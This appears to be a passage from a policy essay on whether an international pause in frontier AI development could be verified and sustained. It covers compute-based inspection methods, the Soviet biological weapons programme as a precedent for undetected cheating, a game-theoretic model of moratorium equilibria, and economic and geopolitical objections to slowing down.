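These releases provide very little evidence about whether rivals would follow a pause. Google had probably finished most of the work on its autumn models before it could have learned of Anthropic's delay. If Google had responded by slowing its own training, the public might not see the effect until well into 2027. Six weeks is also too short a delay to detect. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a complete six-week stop would prevent about 27% growth in that length, and a plausible error in METR's timing of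 human workers could change a model's score by much more.

Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Its author still believes that Anthropic delayed something. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock market listing. False statements there carry legal risk, which makes an invented delay less likely but is a poor substitute for independent inspection.

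### What an inspector would look for

An agreement has to limit something that inspectors can measure. Nobody can directly measure how dangerous a model will be before training it, so many proposals would limit the computing power used for training. Inspectors would look for the chips, electricity and buildings that a large training run requires.

The building, power lines and chip purchases for such a run would be hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip typically performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts, enough electricity for a town, to perform 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days and reach the threshold in California's safety law.

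At the European Union's lower threshold of 10²⁵, the developer would need about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, and could hide the run inside an ordinary data centre. More efficient algorithms make runs easier to hide every year. If efficiency triples each year, a run that needs 45 megawatts today will need about 5 megawatts in two years, so an agreement with a fixed limit would gradually stop working.

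Electricity use also doesn't show what a data centre is doing. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, which they can spread over many sites. Inspectors would need to examine records inside the building, or put tamper-resistant devices on the chips to record how much computing each job uses. They could also rerun small samples of a declared training run and check the results against the developer's records. Engineers have worked on both the devices and the reruns, but no rival governments use either to police an agreement.

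An independent organisation such as METR can inspect a company that invites it, and a national regulator can demand entry to companies on its own territory, but neither can enter a foreign government's laboratory without permission. To have such laboratories inspected, states would have to create a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and let the new body's staff into some of their most sensitive buildings.

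The ratings below are rough judgements of how ready each method is.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Usable now |
| Records of chip production and sales | Who bought advanced chips | Smuggled, rented or home-made chips | Usable now |
| Evaluators inside willing companies | Training plans, tests and use of AI in research | Anything the company keeps from them | Usable now |
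| Whistleblowers | Deliberate deception | Projects whose staff stay silent | Usable now, but unpredictable |
| Foreign inspections of declared data centres | Missing or undeclared chips at those sites | Secret sites | In development |
| Tamper-resistant records on chips | The size of each computing job | Older chips and successful tampering | In development |
| Rerunning samples of a training run | False records of that run | Runs that nobody declared | In development |
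| Detecting secret advances in algorithms from outside | A reduced need for chips | Probably most such advances | Speculative |

Chips are the best place to start checking compliance because a few companies make nearly all of the advanced ones. But American export controls may eventually make them harder to count. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy while China built up its own chip industry. He thought China was many years behind. If it catches up, American sales records will cover much less of what Chinese developers have.

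Amodei's proposed waiting period would be especially hard to check from outside, because satellite images cannot show which model a researcher is using. Evaluators would have to see internal records and decide whether a project was improving capabilities, which the wait forbids, or safety, which it allows, and the two often overlap. Amodei says that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, and METR's autumn investigation there shows that outsiders can learn facts of great public importance. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

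Inspectors would not have to catch every violation immediately. If one developer secretly continued after everyone else stopped, and the length of tasks its models could handle doubled every four months, that length would be about 1.7 times as great after three months and 8 times as great after a year. Three months of undetected cheating might be tolerable, but a year would probably not be. However, Fudenberg and Koh found that when trust is low, quick detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

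### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a state can cheat when nobody inspects it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, but it provided for no routine inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

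The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work was done by an apparently civilian organisation, Biopreparat, whose laboratories could also do legitimate research on vaccines and medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it.

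The West learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the former director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited several of the sites in 1991, but their hosts still denied having worked on weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, gave a fuller account after he moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

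The Soviet Union had violated the treaty for about 15 years before a defector revealed the scale of the violation. Alibek later wrote that he had believed the United States was secretly doing the same. The lack of inspections hid the Soviet violation from the Americans and kept Soviet scientists from learning that the Americans had stopped.

AI would be easier to police than biological weapons in one respect, because training a frontier model currently takes thousands of specialised chips, whereas a laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria in a few rooms. But Biopreparat also shows the limits of visiting a site that has both peaceful and forbidden uses. Visitors to a data centre could see the chips and still not know what the chips had been used for the week before.

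### Whether self-interest could lead states to stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a model of two states to argue that whether each state would gain by breaking a moratorium depends on how bad the states think a loss of control would be. Critics often say that a moratorium is hopeless because each state would gain by breaking it.

Each state chooses once, either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. If either state loses control of the system it built, both lose *C*. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes no such risk but is less likely to win. The size of this disadvantage depends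 on σ, which measures how uncertain the technology is. When σ is small, a little extra speed makes a state almost certain to win.

Take two equally capable states, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its own chance to 82%. It gains 32 percentage points, but in 15% of its wins it loses the prize and also suffers *C*. Pausing is at least as good when

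0.82 × 0.15 × (1 + *C*) ≥ 0.32,

or when *C* is at least about 1.6. Above that level, neither state gains by breaking a joint pause.

If the rival races, pausing cuts the state's own chance of winning from 50% to 18%, so the state will pause only if *C* is at least 8.9. When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, pausing together and racing together are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. Above 8.9, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does.

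The formulas in the paper give these thresholds for other cases:

| Case | A joint pause is an equilibrium when *C* is above | Racing together is no longer one when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| One state ahead by 0.2 (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 3.6 | 1.4 |

In the last row, when *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it. An agreement would then have to give the weaker state some other reason to stop, such as a share of the benefits.

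A *C* of 8.9 means that losing control would be about nine times as bad as a safe win would be good. Anyone who expects losing control to mean human extinction would probably set *C* higher. So in the model, two evenly matched governments that believed in a 15% chance of extinction would stop even without trusting each other. The two governments are still racing, which suggests that their leaders believe the risk is smaller or the prize is larger. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins amounts to saying that *W* is close to 1.

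Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see the danger as greater. Their evidence is mainly open letters, opinion polls and government measures from 2023 to 2025, including an American executive order that Trump has since revoked. They acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

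The model's most questionable assumption is that states that pause together still get superintelligence, and that it is certain to be safe, so they give up none of the prize. A real moratorium might last for decades or end before anyone has learned how to control such a system. MIRI's proposal, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt dangerous advances until development could proceed without catastrophic risks, while people kept access to today's safe applications. A government that doubted development could ever safely resume would gain less from pausing than the model assumes.

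Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states see the same danger and that the contest ends when one wins. They list both assumptions among the model's limitations, and they expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more than two states.

### The case against slowing down

Some critics think rules on pacing would protect the companies already ahead. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, as warning that firms with many lawyers would write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei talks at length about controlling AI but never mentions controlling the officials who would regulate it.

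The waiting period is unlikely to protect the leading companies, since it holds back those with the most capable models and gives others time to catch up. Audits are more of a concern because small companies would find them harder to afford. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which addresses much of this objection but not the worry about antitrust law. If competitors are allowed to agree on how fast to improve their products, they may also find ways to keep prices up. It would be safer for governments to set the limits and for companies only to advise on them.

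Slowing down would also delay whatever good AI can do. Trump told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so by his own account a delay would lead to more deaths. More than 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would save half of them, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. The delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points, even without counting future generations. People who think the risk is tiny, or that safety researchers would waste the extra year, can still reasonably reject a slowdown.

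The hardest objection is that honest countries would slow down while others cheated. Roussel and colleagues cite a writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The American lead is about four to eight months. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, a six-week delay would use up only part of that lead, but two full 90-day waiting periods could use up most or all of it.

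Amodei proposes slowing China down as well, by restricting its access to chips and preventing the theft of American models. That might preserve the American lead during a modest slowdown. But it also gives Chinese officials a reason to see the slowdown as an attempt to contain China, which makes a joint agreement less likely. Governments could reduce the risk by starting with limits small enough that some cheating wouldn't undermine the agreement, and tightening them only as inspections improve.
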